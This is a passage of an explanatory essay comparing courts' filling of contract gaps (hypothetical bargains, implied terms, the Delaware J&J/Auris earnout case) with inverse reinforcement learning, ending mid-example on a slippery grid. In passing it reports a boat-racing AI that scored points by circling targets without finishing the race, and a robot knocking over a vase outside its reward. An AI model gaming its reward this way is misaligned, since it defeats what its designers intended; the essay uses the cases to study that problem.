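# Is filling gaps in contracts the same as learning preferences? Hypothetical bargains and inverse reinforcement learning compared

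## What exactly is being compared?

No contract covers everything that can happen. When a dispute is about an event the contract doesn't address, a court may supply the missing term. This is called gap-filling, and on a common account the court asks what the parties would have agreed to had they considered the event. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a machine learning method, a program observes how someone behaves and estimates what that person is trying to achieve. Both are used to infer aims that nobody wrote down, starting from a record of what people said or did. The identity claim is that they are the same operation, so a judge who fills a gap is doing value learning (learning what people want or value).

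Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "one operation" means, and on details of both practices that the slogan leaves out.

### Why contracts have gaps

Lawyers and economists measure real contracts against a "complete contingent contract", which nobody has ever written. *Contract Law* (Craswell, 1998), an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the subject, describes it as a contract that would spell out each party's rights and duties under every possible state of affairs.

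*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, gives several reasons why contracts have gaps. People fail to foresee events, or foresee them and decide that drafting a term would cost more than it is worth. A term would also be useless if it depended on facts a court could never verify. Sometimes the parties leave a matter open on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a judge with better information settle it later. And sometimes one side keeps quiet because raising the matter would reveal information it would rather hide. Even a one-line deal to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. The parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

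The reason a contract is silent affects how much anyone can learn from the silence. The legal scholars Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, distinguish silence that follows a disagreement from silence about a point the parties understood but did not bother to write down, and from silence about a point they never considered. If the parties fought over a point and gave up, there may be no shared wish to discover. Arbel and Hoffman also warn that scholars dispute the meaning of "gap". Parties who omit a term because they know what the law will supply, and like it, have arguably left no gap. For the comparison with IRL, it is enough to define a gap as any contingency the contract does not settle, whatever the reason.

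### A cellar without power

Suppose a collector pays a warehouse a monthly fee to store wine in a cooled room. The written contract covers the fee, the length of storage and the collector's right to fetch bottles. It has no terms on power cuts, including whether the warehouse must have a backup generator or warn the collector, and who bears the loss if the cooling stops. One summer the power fails, the warehouse has no generator, and the wine spoils. The collector asks for compensation and the warehouse refuses. No statute or earlier case settles the dispute.

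These facts don't explain why the contract is silent about outages. The manager may never have thought about them. Both sides may have thought about them and judged them too rare to be worth a lawyer's time. Or the warehouse may have known that the local grid was unreliable and said nothing.

### Express terms, implied terms and default rules

An express term is one the parties stated, in writing or aloud, while an implied term binds them although they never stated it. The UK Supreme Court considered a dispute over a missing term in *Barton and others v Morris and another in place of Gwyn-Jones (deceased)* (2023). The company Foxpace had agreed orally to pay Mr Barton £1.2 million if he introduced a buyer who paid £6.5 million for a London property. He introduced a buyer, but the price fell to £6 million after it emerged that the property lay in an area reserved for building a railway. The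 agreement did not cover a sale below £6.5 million.

The judges considered three ways in which the contract itself could entitle Mr Barton to a fee. The first was an express term, but the only express promise concerned a sale at £6.5 million or more. The second was a term implied on the facts of this particular deal. The third was a term implied by law, which the law attaches to a whole class of contracts, such as contracts for services where the parties fixed no price. Three of the five judges found no such term in the short agreement, express or implied, and he got nothing. The two dissenters would have given him a reasonable fee, which the trial judge had put at £435,000, under a term implied by law.

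A default rule is a term the law supplies unless the parties agree otherwise. Craswell shows that a court can choose which default rule to apply but cannot avoid having one, because a refusal to enforce an incomplete contract would also be a rule about what the parties owe each other where they left the matter open. The same is true if the court refuses only to add a term. If the judge in the wine case does this, the collector bears the loss, which is as much a rule about power cuts as a duty to own a generator would be.

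Default rules differ in how much a court must know about the parties. Some require close study of the deal, while others require almost none. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project*, give the example of the market damages rule, which a court can apply once it knows the difference between the market price and the contract price, without considering what the buyer hoped for.

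Legal theorists also distinguish interpretation from construction, which bears on the identity claim. Klass (2018), in *Interpretation and Construction in Contract Law*, uses "interpretation" for finding the meaning of what people said or did, and "construction" for determining its legal effect. Interpretation draws on the skills everyone uses daily to work out other people's beliefs and intentions, while rules of construction come from the law. Gap-filling is traditionally classed as construction, which looks less like working out what someone thinks. But Arbel and Hoffman treat the written document as partial evidence of the bargain, much like a witness's testimony, and argue that filling gaps is more a matter of interpretation than scholars have supposed.

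### The hypothetical bargain

The hypothetical bargain is the term the parties would have agreed to if they had negotiated about the contingency when they made the contract. Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, calls the idea that courts should "mimic the parties' will" the most broadly accepted principle of gap-filling, but adds that this will is hypothetical. The contract has a gap, so nobody knows what the parties would have consented to.

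Economists apply the idea using an argument about joint surplus, which is a term's value to both parties together minus its costs. Suppose backup power is worth more to the collector than it costs the warehouse. Then both can gain from a contract that requires it, provided the storage fee rises by more than the warehouse's cost and less than the collector's benefit. If backup power costs more than it is worth to the collector, both do better with a lower fee and no generator. Rational parties would therefore choose the term with the larger joint surplus and divide that surplus through the price. On this argument, a court needs a fair idea of what the parties wanted and what things cost them, but it need not reconstruct a hypothetical negotiation line by line.

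Craswell points out that this shortcut can fail when the parties are badly informed, because the term they would have chosen may not be the one that maximises their surplus. A court could also ask either what this collector and this warehouse would have agreed to, with their quirks and blind spots, or what sensible people in their position would have agreed to. English law takes the second approach, as its highest court confirmed in 2015, so a finding about what these two parties privately wanted does not settle the matter.

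### Rewards, policies and learning what people want

On the machine-learning side, the basic object is the reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome or action according to how good it is for an agent. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may meet. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns a high reward.

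Designers write incomplete reward functions, much as people write incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system scored well by circling a cluster of targets and never finished the race. The reward function was adequate for the situations its designers had anticipated, but not for this one.

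IRL works in the opposite direction, from behaviour to reward function. The program assumes that the person was pursuing some goal with at least moderate competence, and looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000. Suppose a program has a record showing that the wine collector pays extra for cooled storage, carries bottles home in an insulated box and once turned down a cheaper cellar that was too warm. A reward function that puts a high value on the condition of the wine would explain all of this, but so would one that puts a high value on resale price. Much of the mathematics of IRL concerns this kind of ambiguity.

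Value learning covers any method by which a machine learns what people want or value. IRL is one such method. In another, people judge a sample of the machine's actions, and the machine predicts how they would judge the rest. So even if gap-filling is not IRL, it may still be another kind of value learning.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield connect the two fields with a story about a vase. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and gets a reward for each box. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward function doesn't cover vases. A human worker whose contract also pays per box and doesn't mention vases walks around it. The worker takes the contract to include an implied term against breaking things, because courts, employers and neighbours would all blame whoever broke something.

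The story is often a reader's first reason to suspect that the two subjects are the same. It pairs the contract with the reward function, because both are incomplete instructions to an agent, and implied terms supply what is missing. The claim that filling gaps is the same as learning preferences needs a different pairing, in which the contract is behaviour that reveals the parties' aims and the judge takes the place of the learning program. Accepting the first pairing does not commit one to the second.

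### Three versions of the identity claim

The strongest version, (a), holds that the two procedures take in the same sort of evidence, draw the same inference from it, return the same sort of answer and put it to the same use. Nobody seems to have defended this outright. The nearest thing in the literature is a passing remark in the Foresight Institute's notes on a talk by Gillian Hadfield, where a questioner suggests that filling gaps from the record of past cases is "a bit like machine learning". Hadfield answers that case law is fairly new and that people were completing contracts using shared norms long before it.

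Scholars of law and AI mostly draw parallels between the two fields. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) observes that judges and AI systems both have to apply general principles faithfully in unforeseen circumstances, and it proposes adapting methods of legal interpretation for AI. That proposal does not require the two tasks to be identical. Version (a) is therefore a reconstruction. Writers such as Arbel and Hoffman model the reading of contracts as inference from evidence, and version (a) extends that model to everything a court does when it fills a gap.

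The natural way to test version (a) is to substitute an IRL program for the court. If the program, given the court's evidence, would return the term the court ought to supply, in hard cases as well as easy ones, that would be strong evidence for version (a). A difference in principle at even one stage would be evidence against it, and there is already a possible example. In *Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas Services Trust Company (Jersey) Limited* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that a belief that the parties would have agreed to a term is necessary for implying it but not sufficient. Under that rule, a judge who knew exactly what both sides wanted would still need further grounds for implying the term. This is one doctrine in one legal system, but version (a) is a claim about gap-filling in general, so even one exception is difficult to reconcile with it.

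Version (b) is more modest. It holds that the two procedures share an inference step, in which the court or the program infers the hidden aims that best explain what people did. In economic models of contract, the parties' hidden aims and costs are called their "type". Version (b) can be true even if what the court then does with its estimate has no counterpart in IRL. It gains support if one can write a court's reasoning in the same form as the program's, and if new evidence about the parties moves both answers in the same direction. In the wine case, proof that the collector had turned down a cheaper cellar for being too warm should make the judge more inclined to find a duty to keep backup power, and should also raise the program's estimate of how much the collector values the wine's condition.

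Courts seem to fill some gaps without estimating anyone's aims, as when they apply the market damages rule, and this counts against version (b). A defender can reply that judges made the inference earlier, when they chose a rule to suit most buyers and sellers, and that later courts merely reuse the result. This reply has some force, but the inference is then about typical parties, not these ones, and the defender needs evidence that judges chose the rule that way. Klass describes a harder case for version (b), in which default rules apply because there is no evidence of what the parties intended. The court then has nothing to infer their intentions from, so what it does is hard to distinguish from making no inference.

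Version (c) is only the claim that gap-filling is value learning in the broad sense of trying to find out what people value. It does not require a common method, or a machine, although value learning usually refers to something machines do. The courts' professed aim supports this version, as would evidence that judges revise a term when they learn that it does not match what people in the trade care about. Rules that serve some other end count against it. Craswell notes that lawmakers may choose a rule purely for its simplicity when they cannot tell which rule would work best if left in force. A rule chosen for that reason is not a finding about anyone's values.

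Version (c) also risks being trivially true. If every attempt to find out what people value counts as value learning, then so do market research and choosing a birthday present. The claim has to exclude something to be worth asserting, and much then depends on whose values count and whether a community's norms are among them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call building AI that can learn a community's norms "a distinct research program" from building AI that learns preferences, because norms emerge from the interaction of many people and do not reduce to what each of them prefers. If the term that protects the vase or the wine comes from such norms, a court that supplies it has learned something, though perhaps not what the collector and the warehouse wanted.

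## How do courts work out what the parties would have agreed?

Imagining the hypothetical bargain is only one part of how a judge deals with a gap. When the dispute is about a term missing from one particular deal, English and American decisions usually involve five steps, though no statute or leading case lists them all and judges often combine them. In the wine case, the steps would be as follows.

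1. The judge reads the express terms. If the warehouse had promised to keep the room at 12 degrees at all times, that promise would decide the case.
2. The judge decides whether there is a gap. A contract that never mentions power cuts can still settle who bears the loss, for example through a clause that excludes the warehouse's liability for any damage to the wine.
3. The judge asks what the parties would have agreed about power cuts when they made the contract, given what they knew then and not what everyone knows now that the wine has spoiled.
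4. The judge applies a threshold. Courts do not add every term that the parties would probably have accepted, so the collector must show something more, such as that the deal makes no business sense without the term.
5. The judge states the term. A duty to own a generator and a duty to tell customers that there isn't one would both help the collector, but they cost the warehouse very different amounts.

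The third step is the one that resembles IRL. In the two leading recent cases, however, a different step decided the result.

### Business efficacy and the officious bystander

English judges have developed their threshold for implying a term over more than a century. In *The Moorcock* (1889), the owners of a Thames wharf agreed that a steamship could unload at their jetty, where both sides knew it would rest on the riverbed at low tide. The ship settled on uneven ground and was damaged. The contract didn't mention the riverbed's condition, and the wharf owners didn't control the riverbed, but the Court of Appeal held them liable. The agreement would have been of little use to a shipowner if nobody had checked the ground, so the judges implied a term to give the agreement "business efficacy".

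The term only required the wharf owners to take reasonable care to find out what the ground was like, and to warn the ship if it was unfit. They did not have to guarantee a safe berth. *Marks and Spencer Plc v BNP Paribas Securities Services Trust Company*, a case digest, gives the general limit that a court implies a term only as far as efficacy requires. A judge who took the same approach to the wine would consider a duty to warn the collector about the missing generator before considering a duty to buy one.

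Lord Justice MacKinnon offered a different test in *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939). He imagined an officious bystander interrupting the negotiations to suggest a clause. If both parties would have hushed him with an irritated "Oh, of course!", the term was too obvious to need writing down. Lord Justice Scrutton had imagined much the same exchange in a 1918 case.

Under the bystander test, a court adds a term only if both parties would have agreed to it without stopping to think. This makes the test narrower than the economists' version of the hypothetical bargain, which would include any generator worth its cost. If a bystander had suggested a generator, the collector would have said "of course", but the manager would have asked who was going to pay. The term therefore fails the test, even though they would have reached a deal after some haggling.

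The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, drew these strands together in *BP Refinery (Westernport) v Shire of Hastings* (1977). Lord Simon listed five conditions for an implied term:

- it must be reasonable and equitable;
- it must be necessary to give the contract business efficacy, so a contract that works without the term does not get it;
- it must be so obvious that it goes without saying;
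- a court must be able to express it clearly;
- it must not contradict any express term.

Of these, only obviousness is directly about what the parties had in mind. The ban on contradiction holds the judge to the terms already in the contract. The need for clear expression concerns the wording of the implied term. Similarly, in a 1973 building case, the House of Lords refused to imply a term when at least four different ones were possible.

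### Two months' rent

The UK Supreme Court restated the law in the *Marks and Spencer* case of 2015. The retailer rented floors of a London building from BNP under leases that ran until 2018. The basic rent for each floor was £919,800 a year plus tax, payable in advance in equal quarterly instalments. Marks and Spencer could end a lease early, on 24 January 2012, if it gave six months' notice, owed no rent on that date and paid an exit fee of another £919,800 plus tax.

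Marks and Spencer gave notice, paid the full quarter's rent due on 25 December, and paid the exit fee in the middle of January. The lease ended on 24 January. The company had therefore paid for two months in which it had no right to be in the building, and it wanted that money back, about £150,000 a floor before tax. No term in the lease provided for a refund.

The retailer had a reasonable commercial argument. If it had paid the exit fee before Christmas, both sides would have known by 25 December that the lease was about to end, and only part of the quarter's rent would have fallen due. It seemed odd that paying a few weeks later should cost the retailer two months' rent. The High Court agreed and implied a right to a refund, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal.

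The court relied on the general law on rent and the terms of the lease, and little on what this landlord and this tenant wanted. English law has long treated rent paid in advance as indivisible, so a tenant whose lease ends mid-quarter gets nothing back. An Act of 1870 divides other rents by the day but does not change this. People who draft leases know the rule. Because the parties had signed a full, professionally drafted lease against that background, the judges would have needed a very clear case before attributing to them an intention to depart from it. The oddity about the exit fee did not make the lease unworkable or absurd. The lease also required service charges to be repaid, which suggests that its drafters could write a refund clause when they wanted one.

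Lord Neuberger, who gave the leading judgment, also clarified Lord Simon's list. He thought that business necessity and obviousness are alternatives, although a term that meets one condition will nearly always meet the other. Reasonableness rarely adds anything, because a term that passes the other tests is unlikely to be unfair. Necessity is also not absolute. *Supreme Court decision in Marks and Spencer plc v BNP Paribas*, a note by the property barristers at Falcon Chambers, states the test as whether the contract would lack commercial or practical coherence without the term. Lord Neuberger accepted that this involves a value judgment, so two judges could agree on every fact about the parties and still disagree about whether a term met the test.

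Implying a term also does not depend critically on proof of what the parties actually intended. The judge asks what "notional reasonable people" in their position would have agreed, so the aims the judge estimates may not be those of the actual parties.

Lawyers still argue about whether implying a term is separate from interpreting the contract. In a 2009 appeal from Belize, Lord Hoffmann treated an implied term as part of what the whole document would mean to a reasonable reader. Lord Neuberger later separated the two again. He held that a court must work out what the express words mean before it considers adding to them. In *Belize It or Not* (2016), the legal scholar Joanna McCunn calls Lord Neuberger's approach retrogressive and fears that it will make the law incoherent. The dispute bears on version (b) of the identity claim, which concerns a shared inference step. For Lord Hoffmann,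 a judge who implies a term is inferring what the parties' whole document means. Lord Neuberger's approach also requires the term to meet a threshold that the parties did not set and that no amount of evidence about their wishes can lower.

### Wood v. Lucy and the covenant of good faith

The best-known American example is *Wood v. Lucy, Lady Duff-Gordon*, which New York's highest court decided in 1917. Lucy was a fashion designer whose endorsement helped to sell other people's clothes. She gave Otis Wood the exclusive right to market her endorsements for at least a year, and he agreed to pay her half the profits and give her monthly accounts. He sued her when she endorsed goods without his knowledge. She argued that there was no contract because Wood had never promised to do anything, and would have owed her nothing if he had made no effort to market her endorsements.

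Judge Cardozo held that Wood had promised to use reasonable efforts, although the document didn't say so. Lucy had tied her income for a year to one man's work, and Wood had agreed to account for profits every month. Neither term made much sense unless both parties assumed that he would try to earn some profits. Cardozo quoted *The Moorcock* on business efficacy, so he applied the English threshold, but he found it was met by reasoning from the parties' aims. Of all the cases in this section, this one comes closest to what an IRL program does, because Cardozo looked for the purpose that would explain the recorded behaviour and inferred the missing term from it.

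American courts have several doctrines for supplying missing terms. Under a rule in the influential *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, for example, they supply a term that is reasonable in the circumstances. In Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest corporate deals, courts mainly use the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, which is part of every contract. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court described two uses for it.

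One is to control discretion. In a 1948 case, a contract allowed an underwriter to cancel a sale if, in its "absolute judgment", market conditions made the sale inadvisable. The court held that the underwriter still had to judge honestly and in good faith. A 2017 partnership case went a little further. The agreement let the managing partner proceed with a deal despite a conflict of interest if an independent committee or the outside investors approved. The investors alleged that the partner had used a committee that was not independent and had sent them misleading information. The court held that, if the allegations were true, the partner had breached an implied duty not to undermine the safeguards it relied on.

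The judges also use the covenant for events that the parties neither anticipated nor provided for. In those cases they imply a term only to protect expectations that both sides held when they signed, and they call the power a "limited and extraordinary remedy".

German courts have developed *ergänzende Vertragsauslegung*, or supplementary interpretation, from Section 157 of the German Civil Code, which requires judges to interpret contracts in accordance with good faith and customary practice. The judge first looks for a point on which the contract is incomplete when measured against the parties' own plan. The judge then works out the parties' hypothetical will, which is what they would have agreed, as honest partners giving fair weight to each other's interests, if they had thought of the case. Good faith is therefore part of the hypothetical question. The typical gap is one that the parties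 left by oversight, and Delaware's judges are reluctant to fill such gaps.

### Johnson & Johnson and the surgical robot

That reluctance cost a group of sellers about $300 million in January 2026. The dispute went back to February 2019, when Johnson & Johnson (J&J) agreed to buy Auris Health, a surgical robotics company, for $3.4 billion upfront and up to $2.35 billion later. The later money was an earnout, a part of the price that the buyer owes only if the business reaches agreed targets after the sale. For Milestone 1, one of the ten targets, J&J would owe $400 million if Auris's new operating-room robot, the iPlatform, obtained a "510(k) premarket notification" for two kinds of abdominal surgery by the end of 2021.

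A company can get permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device in the United States by filing a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with no equivalent can go through De Novo classification, which usually takes longer and requires more data. Both routes existed when the parties signed the agreement, but the parties tied all eight regulatory milestones to 510(k) alone. J&J also promised to pursue those milestones with commercially reasonable efforts, which the agreement defined by reference to how J&J treated its own "priority" devices.

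In August 2019, four months after the deal closed, the FDA told the companies that first-generation surgical robots could no longer use 510(k). The following January, it confirmed that the iPlatform could go through De Novo instead. J&J's regulatory staff expected this to have little effect on the timetable. But in April 2020, J&J wrote the value of all the milestones down to zero, citing the FDA's change, and recorded a gain of about $984 million.

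By then J&J had already set the project back in other ways. Soon after the purchase, it had made the iPlatform compete against one of its own robots. The iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the two projects, knowing that this would cause delay. It dropped the iPlatform at the end of 2021 without submitting it to the FDA, and never paid any of the earnout. Fortis Advisors, which represented the former Auris shareholders, had sued in October 2020.

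### The duty that the trial court added

In September 2024, Vice Chancellor Lori Will of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, found that J&J had broken its express promise of priority efforts. But a De Novo clearance is not a 510(k) notification, so even a buyer that did its best could no longer have met Milestone 1 as written.

Will first found that the agreement had a gap: it had no term for what would happen if the 510(k) route closed. The evidence suggested that nobody had expected it to close. Witnesses testified that the two sides had never discussed another route. The founder of Auris called 510(k) the "only logical pathway" for such a robot at the time, and notes of a May 2020 call recorded the same assumption. The FDA had voiced doubts in October 2018, but Will took these to concern a mismatch between the iPlatform and the older robot that Auris had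 picked for comparison. Auris had fixed that by choosing a better match and dropping one planned use.

Will then cited a Delaware precedent under which the court supplies the term the parties would have agreed to if they had considered the issue from their original bargaining positions. The obvious goal of Milestone 1 was to get the robot approved, so parties who knew that 510(k) would close to surgical robots would not have named it as the route to approval.

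This establishes what the parties would have left out of the contract, but not yet what they would have put in, or at what price. J&J objected on appeal that nothing showed it would have accepted the harder route for the same money. The best answer is in Will's findings about the burden of switching routes. The FDA wanted clinical data from the iPlatform on either route, and De Novo review would have added only about two months to a schedule in which Auris had built a five-month margin. If the switch made so little difference, the parties had little reason to renegotiate the price over it.

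Will then stated the implied term, which required J&J to use commercially reasonable efforts to obtain De Novo clearance for Milestone 1. J&J had not done so. To value the loss, Will used a blend of the parties' own forecasts, which put the chance of approval at 75% at the time of the merger. Three quarters of $400 million is $300 million, and *Strategic Earnout Drafting Implications from Delaware Supreme Court in J&J/Auris* (Java, 2026) gives that figure for this part of the award. The other missed milestones, a separate finding of fraud, and interest brought the total to just over $1 billion.

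### Where the two courts parted

On 12 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court struck out the implied duty, along with the $300 million. Justice LeGrow's opinion disagreed with Will at the second step, holding that there was no gap to fill. The court therefore did not decide whether Will had correctly judged what the parties would have agreed.

LeGrow reasoned partly from the contract's text. The parties had repeatedly written "510(k)", even though De Novo already existed, rather than "regulatory approval" or "510(k) or any successor pathway". Elsewhere they had allowed J&J to consider "developments from the FDA" in deciding how much effort to make, and had acknowledged that some or all of the earnout might never become payable. LeGrow concluded that the parties had foreseen that the FDA might affect the route and had left that risk with the sellers.

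The closest precedent was a 1998 case about mobile phones. A partner had promised not to compete in "Cellular Service", which the contract defined by the licences that existed at the time. Regulators later created a new class of wireless licence, and the other partners asked the court to extend the promise to it. The judges refused, even though nobody could have named the new licences when the contract was signed. The sellers of Auris had a weaker case, because they could have named De Novo but did not.

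The reasoning also concerned foreseeability. Delaware courts apply the covenant to developments the parties could not have anticipated, not to those they merely failed to consider. In a 2010 case, retired executives complained that their company had bought back their shares at book value just before a lucrative sale of the business. They lost because the share plan allowed the company to buy the shares at any time and they could have anticipated a later sale. By that standard, the wine collector would probably lose too, because anyone who rents a cooled room can foresee a power cut.

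Here the two courts drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. LeGrow read the FDA's letter of October 2018 as a warning that the 510(k) route might not suit a robot with new technology. The agency repeated its concerns at a meeting in November. It also announced that it was modernising the 510(k) programme, and in December it proposed a rule to steer novel devices towards De Novo. The sellers replied that 510(k) was still much the likelier route, and the opinion itself records that the FDA assured Auris after the announcement that 510(k) remained appropriate. LeGrow answered that this argument concerned how likely the risk was, not whether it was foreseeable, and that even a small risk is foreseeable if experienced companies could have bargained over it.

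That standard is demanding. Experienced companies in a heavily regulated industry can foresee most of what a regulator might do, so the covenant will rarely apply there. The standard also means that a contract can be silent on an event without having a gap. The Delaware Supreme Court describes the merger agreement as silent on what would happen if the FDA changed course, then holds that there was no gap. The two statements are consistent if the existing terms already give an answer. On the court's reading they did, because J&J owed nothing for Milestone 1 without a 510(k) notification. Will had read the same silence as leaving the matter open.

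The rest of the contract award survived because J&J had expressly promised to pursue the later milestones. Once the iPlatform had De Novo clearance for one kind of surgery, it could have served as its own forerunner in later 510(k) applications, so the promise obliged J&J to seek De Novo clearance. J&J pointed out that De Novo applications in general succeed about half the time, against roughly 85% for 510(k), but the court held that these averages did not undermine Will's specific findings about the iPlatform. J&J had not sought the clearance, so it owed damages for the later milestones. It owed no part of the $400 million prize, which depended on a different kind of clearance. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that acted for the sellers, put the final judgment at about $811 million.

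Suppose an IRL program had replaced the court, as in the test for version (a) of the identity claim, and had received the whole trial record. Its output might well have matched Will's conclusion that both sides cared a great deal about getting the robot approved and very little about the form of the approval. Even if accurate, that conclusion would not have restored the $300 million under Delaware law.

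Someone who thinks filling gaps is the same as learning preferences can reply that a finding of "no gap" is an inference about the parties' aims. On this view, two experienced companies that knew about De Novo but wrote only "510(k)" revealed who had accepted the risk. Parts of the opinion support this, since LeGrow repeatedly describes the wording as the parties' choice. But the rule also covers foreseeable risks that neither party thought of. In those cases the parties made no choice that a judge or a program could learn from. The Delaware court still refuses to supply the term, whereas a German court might treat the oversight as a reason to supply it.

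## How does inverse reinforcement learning get from behaviour to preferences?

Before an IRL program could stand in for a court, somebody would have to put the case into mathematical form. The usual form is a Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes one choice after another in a world that responds partly by chance. It has five parts, which for the wine collector might be:

- a set of states, such as "wine sound, in the cooled cellar";
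- a set of actions, such as renewing the storage contract or moving the bottles to a cheaper, warmer cellar;
- transition probabilities, such as the chance that a year in the warm cellar spoils the wine;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much less a reward counts for each period of delay;
- a reward function.

The value V of a state is the total discounted reward the person can expect from that state onward under a given policy. The Q-value of an action is the same total if the person takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. Moving the bottles to the warm cellar saves money this year, but its Q-value also includes the loss from bottles that spoil by next year. In each state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value.

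In the inverse problem, the program has the first four parts and a record of what someone did, but not the reward function. It therefore starts with a lot of information that a court would have to establish from evidence. For example, a judge may hear witnesses on how likely the parties thought a power cut was, whereas a standard IRL program takes the probabilities as given.

### Ng and Russell's condition

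*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins with an easy case, in which the program knows the person's whole policy and assumes it is optimal. The paper labels the actions so that the person's choice in every state is a₁. It attaches rewards to states, so the reward in the current state is the same whatever the person does next. As Oh explains in the university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a₁ is therefore optimal exactly when the states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to.

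The values themselves depend on the reward. If R lists the reward in each state and P₁ is the table of transition probabilities under a₁, then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this gives the condition for R to explain the behaviour:

$$(P_1 - P_a)(I - \gamma P_1)^{-1}R \succeq 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here P_a is the table for the other action, and the sign ⪰ means that every entry on the left is at least zero.

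A reward of zero everywhere always meets the condition, because it makes the left side zero. Any constant reward also meets it, because every state then has the same value and no action can lead to a better one. Any recorded behaviour is therefore consistent with a person who cares about nothing, or equally about everything.

Ng and Russell therefore needed a second criterion. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they turned the search into an optimisation problem, looking among the rewards that pass the test for the one that scores best on further properties, such as the margin by which the observed policy beats the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but the designers of the method chose to prefer a large margin, and nothing in the person's behaviour supports that choice.

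### Behaviour as a noisy sign

People also make mistakes, and a program that assumes perfect choices will misread them. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), treated each action as evidence of what the person wants. In their model, someone with reward function R who is in state s takes action a with probability

$$P(a \mid s,R) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*(s,b)}}$$

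where Q* is the Q-value under the best policy for R, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β (they write α) says how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best action. The program starts with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate reward function before it sees any behaviour. It multiplies the prior by the probability of each observed action, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

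Suppose the collector can either renew in the cooled cellar or move to the warm one, and the cooled cellar costs 2 units more. For simplicity, assume the choice has no effect on later years, so each Q-value is just this year's reward. A collector who loves wine values the cooling at 3 units, so renewing is worth 1 unit more than moving. A collector who mainly wants to save money values it at 1 unit, so renewing is worth 1 unit less. With β = 1, the wine lover renews with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), about 73%, and the saver with probability about 27%.

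If the program starts by treating the two types as equally likely, one renewal raises the probability that the person is a wine lover to 73%, and three raise it to 95%. With β = 0.1, three renewals raise it only to 57%, because someone that erratic might well have renewed by accident. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends heavily on β, which the program's designer may have had to guess.

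A third type might be a dealer who doesn't drink wine but values cooling at 3 units because warm wine sells for less. If all three types start out equally likely, then after three renewals the wine lover and the dealer each have a probability of about 49%, and the saver has 2%. A thousand more renewals would not distinguish the wine lover from the dealer. But if there were a risk of power cuts, the dealer might be content with insurance that pays the market price of spoiled bottles, while the wine lover would rather have a generator.

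Ramachandran and Amir give a four-state example of the same difficulty, in which a high reward in any one of three states explains the behaviour. They conclude that the program should keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. If it then has to act on the person's behalf, it can minimise expected loss by following the policy that is optimal for the probability-weighted average of the rewards. They tested the method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, using simulated agents that acted well but not perfectly. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm.

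They also showed that, when the program sees a complete and optimal policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm gives the same answer as the Bayesian method with a prior under which most states are likely to have a reward near zero. So the older method also had a prior, but an unstated one.

The model assumes that the person follows the same policy throughout the record and is trying to earn reward rather than, say, experimenting to see what happens. A person who knows about the program might also act to inform it, which researchers study as cooperative IRL.

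### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

The tie between the wine lover and the dealer is an example of a general problem. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The reward is then only partially identifiable, meaning the data narrow it down to a set but no further.

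Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change how policies rank. A less obvious example is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. In effect, it moves reward from one time to another, adjusting the amount to cancel the effect of discounting.

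Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a person who can go straight from a start to a finish or stop somewhere on the way. Suppose the person's discount factor, γ, is 0.9. Add a bonus of 9 for entering the stop and a penalty of 10 for leaving it one period later. After discounting, the penalty counts as 9 when the person decides whether to stop, so it cancels the bonus and the person behaves as before. But if someone uses the altered reward to plan for a person with a discount factor of 0.5, the penalty counts as only 5. The stop then looks 4 units better than it should, which may change the plan.

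Whether such ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate show that if people choose by Ramachandran and Amir's noisy rule, and the program is given that rule, complete data on their behaviour determines the ranking of all policies in the environment where they acted. If people always act optimally, the program can learn which policies are best but usually not how the others rank, because optimal behaviour doesn't show how much worse they are. Mistakes made under the noisy rule help to show this, because people make small mistakes more often than large ones.

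So the wrong reward may work well enough for imitating someone in a familiar setting. But a judge who fills a gap has to say what the parties wanted in a situation the record doesn't cover, where the differences between equally good explanations matter.

### The slippery grid

Two rewards can agree completely in one environment and disagree completely in another. Skalse and Abate show this with an agent that can try to move up, down, left or right on a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way.

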